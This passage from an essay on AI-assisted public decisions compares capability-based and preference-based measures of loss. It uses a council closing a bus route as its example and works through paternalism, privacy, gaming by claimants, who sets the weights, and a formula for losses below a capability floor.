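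The second condition is so strict that the closure also wrongs Karl if the cost of parking sets back even one of his goals slightly and nothing makes up for it. Since the conditions only determine whether someone is wronged, they can't show that Ruth's loss is much larger than Karl's. They also need a supplement for someone whose *Q*\* was already empty, since it would still be empty after a further loss. London and Heidari say that others must at least not reduce such a person's access to basic capabilities any further.

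London and Heidari's account of benefit addresses a problem that measures based on counting options cannot solve. A smart speaker that plays music on command gives people something new to do, but for many of them it advances neither a basic capability nor any goal they care about. London and Heidari call this a weak benefit. By the same reasoning, a coloured lamp would not compensate Mei for the room she can no longer enter.

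They don't intend anyone to turn the model into software that checks compliance automatically, and they expect serious ethical and technical difficulties if somebody tries. For now, the model is more useful as a list of questions for designers.

### Why not use preferences?

A system that followed people's preferences could skip much of this. The council could ask each passenger how strongly they want to keep the bus. Passengers know things about their own lives that no list covers, such as a friendship that depends on the morning journey, and they can weigh the consequences without an official telling them what a good life contains. This is a strong argument for following preferences when the people affected are adults who understand the decision and have reasonable alternatives.

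Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, criticise the assumption that AI systems should aim to satisfy human preferences. They argue that preferences miss much of the meaning of people's values, and that a single scale of utility neglects values that people can't measure against each other. Standard decision theory also gives no way to tell which preferences are acceptable. They propose that AI systems follow standards that suit their social roles, and that the people with a stake in those standards negotiate them.

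This weakens the case for using preferences alone, but it doesn't show that capabilities are the right replacement. The parties could negotiate a standard that requires a council's adviser to report losses of mobility and medical care, or one that relies mostly on what passengers say they want. If some values can't be measured on one scale, that is also a problem for an index of capabilities.

Preferences may be no easier to estimate than capabilities. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) found that language models simulated people's values more accurately for Australia, North America and Europe than for countries such as Egypt, Jordan and Iraq. In *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being*, Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025) had four models predict the life satisfaction of people in 64 countries. The average error was 1.57 to 1.80 points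 on a ten-point scale, compared with 1.37 for an ordinary statistical regression. The models were least accurate for the least satisfied people, and gave too little weight to how free people felt. Newer models may do better than these, which date from 2024 and early 2025. Asking people directly avoids such errors, but it brings back the problem of people who have learned not to want what they lack.

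### Paternalism

An AI system that ranks Ruth's loss above Karl's may seem to be telling both of them what should matter in their lives. London and Heidari allow one person to override another's choice only under demanding conditions. In their example, a man deep in conversation steps onto the wrong train. His friend may pull him off because she knows where he wants to go, he has missed a relevant fact, there is no time to tell him, and a tug on the arm is a small burden.

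A council planning a bus closure has time to talk to people, so it would rarely meet the third condition. That is a good reason to let people correct their scores and refuse help they don't want, but the council can still consider capabilities when offering help, since nobody has to accept a ramp or a lift to the clinic. The objection is much stronger when a score is used to compel people. In London and Heidari's example, a family installs a monitoring system because they value an older relative's safety, although the relative would rather have privacy.

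### Surveillance

To estimate Ruth's conversion factors, the system would need to know about her health, finances, journeys and perhaps family. People with the most to lose may have the strongest reasons to keep such facts private. A migrant without papers may fear deportation, and a woman whose husband reads her messages can't safely report that he controls her. If the system assumes that people have no problem when they don't report one, it will underestimate their losses.

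The council can limit what it collects, since it doesn't need a permanent record of everyone's life to decide about one bus route. It can also process the data on its own computers, though this may mean using a weaker model, as happened in St. Louis. Sometimes it can avoid individual data. If it put ramps on every bus, for example, it would have less need to find out which passengers use wheelchairs. When help must go to particular people, some loss of privacy is unavoidable, and the council should compare it with the intrusion of the forms and interviews it already uses.

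### Gaming

Once people know which answers raise their scores, some will exaggerate. People could also change their phone use if they learned that it affected their payments. Institutions have similar incentives. A council that wants to report small losses could choose indicators that barely reflect its cuts.

Keeping the formula secret would make cheating harder, but people couldn't see why they had been refused or challenge a mistake. It would also fail Rawls's demand for a public standard. A better compromise is to publish the list and weights, check a random sample of cases, and use several indicators for each capability. Some people would still cheat, as they do with existing tests of need, but a few false claims may do less harm than rules so strict that people like Ruth can't prove their case.

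### Authority to set the weights

Whoever imposes a set of weights needs the right to do so, even if the weights are well chosen. A caseworker with odd priorities affects only one office's cases, but if hundreds of councils use the same model, its developer's choices affect people in all the areas they serve, including places where nobody agreed to those choices.

The natural reply is to have an accountable public body choose the list of capabilities, the minimum levels and the range of acceptable weights, and have the AI system apply them. The system could also show officials how each choice changes the result, which is hard to do by hand for thousands of people. Citizens could then contest the value judgements, provided that officials actually make them and don't just approve the default settings. Some judgements would still remain in the software, such as which alternative routes count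 as usable.

### A floor of capabilities, with preferences above it

London and Heidari's two kinds of meaningful benefit suggest a compromise. Below the minimum levels, what matters is whether a person can reach them. Above them, her own plans generally decide. To turn this into a measure of loss, let *z* be the minimum for a capability, and *x*₀ and *x*₁ the levels a person could reach without and with the decision. Her loss below the floor is the sum over all capabilities of

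max(*z* − *x*₁, 0) − max(*z* − *x*₀, 0)

With a minimum of 5 for each capability, Ruth's levels of 2, 1 and 3 after the closure give a loss of 3 + 4 + 2 = 9. Karl's loss below the minimums is 0. Unlike the simple threshold rule, the formula measures how far people fall below the minimums. It still uses weights, because it counts a point of mobility the same as a point of health.

For people who stay above the floor, the council could ask how many extra minutes of travel a day would be as bad as losing the bus. If Karl says 25 and his colleague says 10, Karl has lost more by this measure. Time is a fairer unit than money because a rich passenger would offer more money to keep the same bus. But it still favours people with hours to spare. This method also counts the concert pianist's injury, which a threshold misses.

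The design partly avoids the conflict between dominance and people's own priorities. The public standard takes precedence below the floor, and personal priorities take precedence above it as long as the system doesn't also use dominance there. If the floor for schooling were 2 and Ann could reach only (6.5, 0.5), the system would record a loss, even though she considers that combination as good as (5, 5). If she could reach both and chose (6.5, 0.5), it would record no loss. The system therefore needs information about what she could have chosen, which data on achieved functionings often don't provide.

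Deciding how much priority the floor should have is harder. If any loss below it outranks every loss above it, someone who slips from 5 to 4.9 in mobility gets priority over someone who loses a career but remains above every minimum. Sen rejected fixed priorities between capabilities for this kind of reason. A council could give shortfalls extra weight instead of absolute priority, but it would then have to decide how many minutes of travel above the floor count as much as a point below it.

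Errors in the estimates also matter most near the floor, because a small mistake there changes which of the two standards applies. If the system estimates a passenger's mobility at between 4 and 6, staff should contact the passenger before relying on the estimate.
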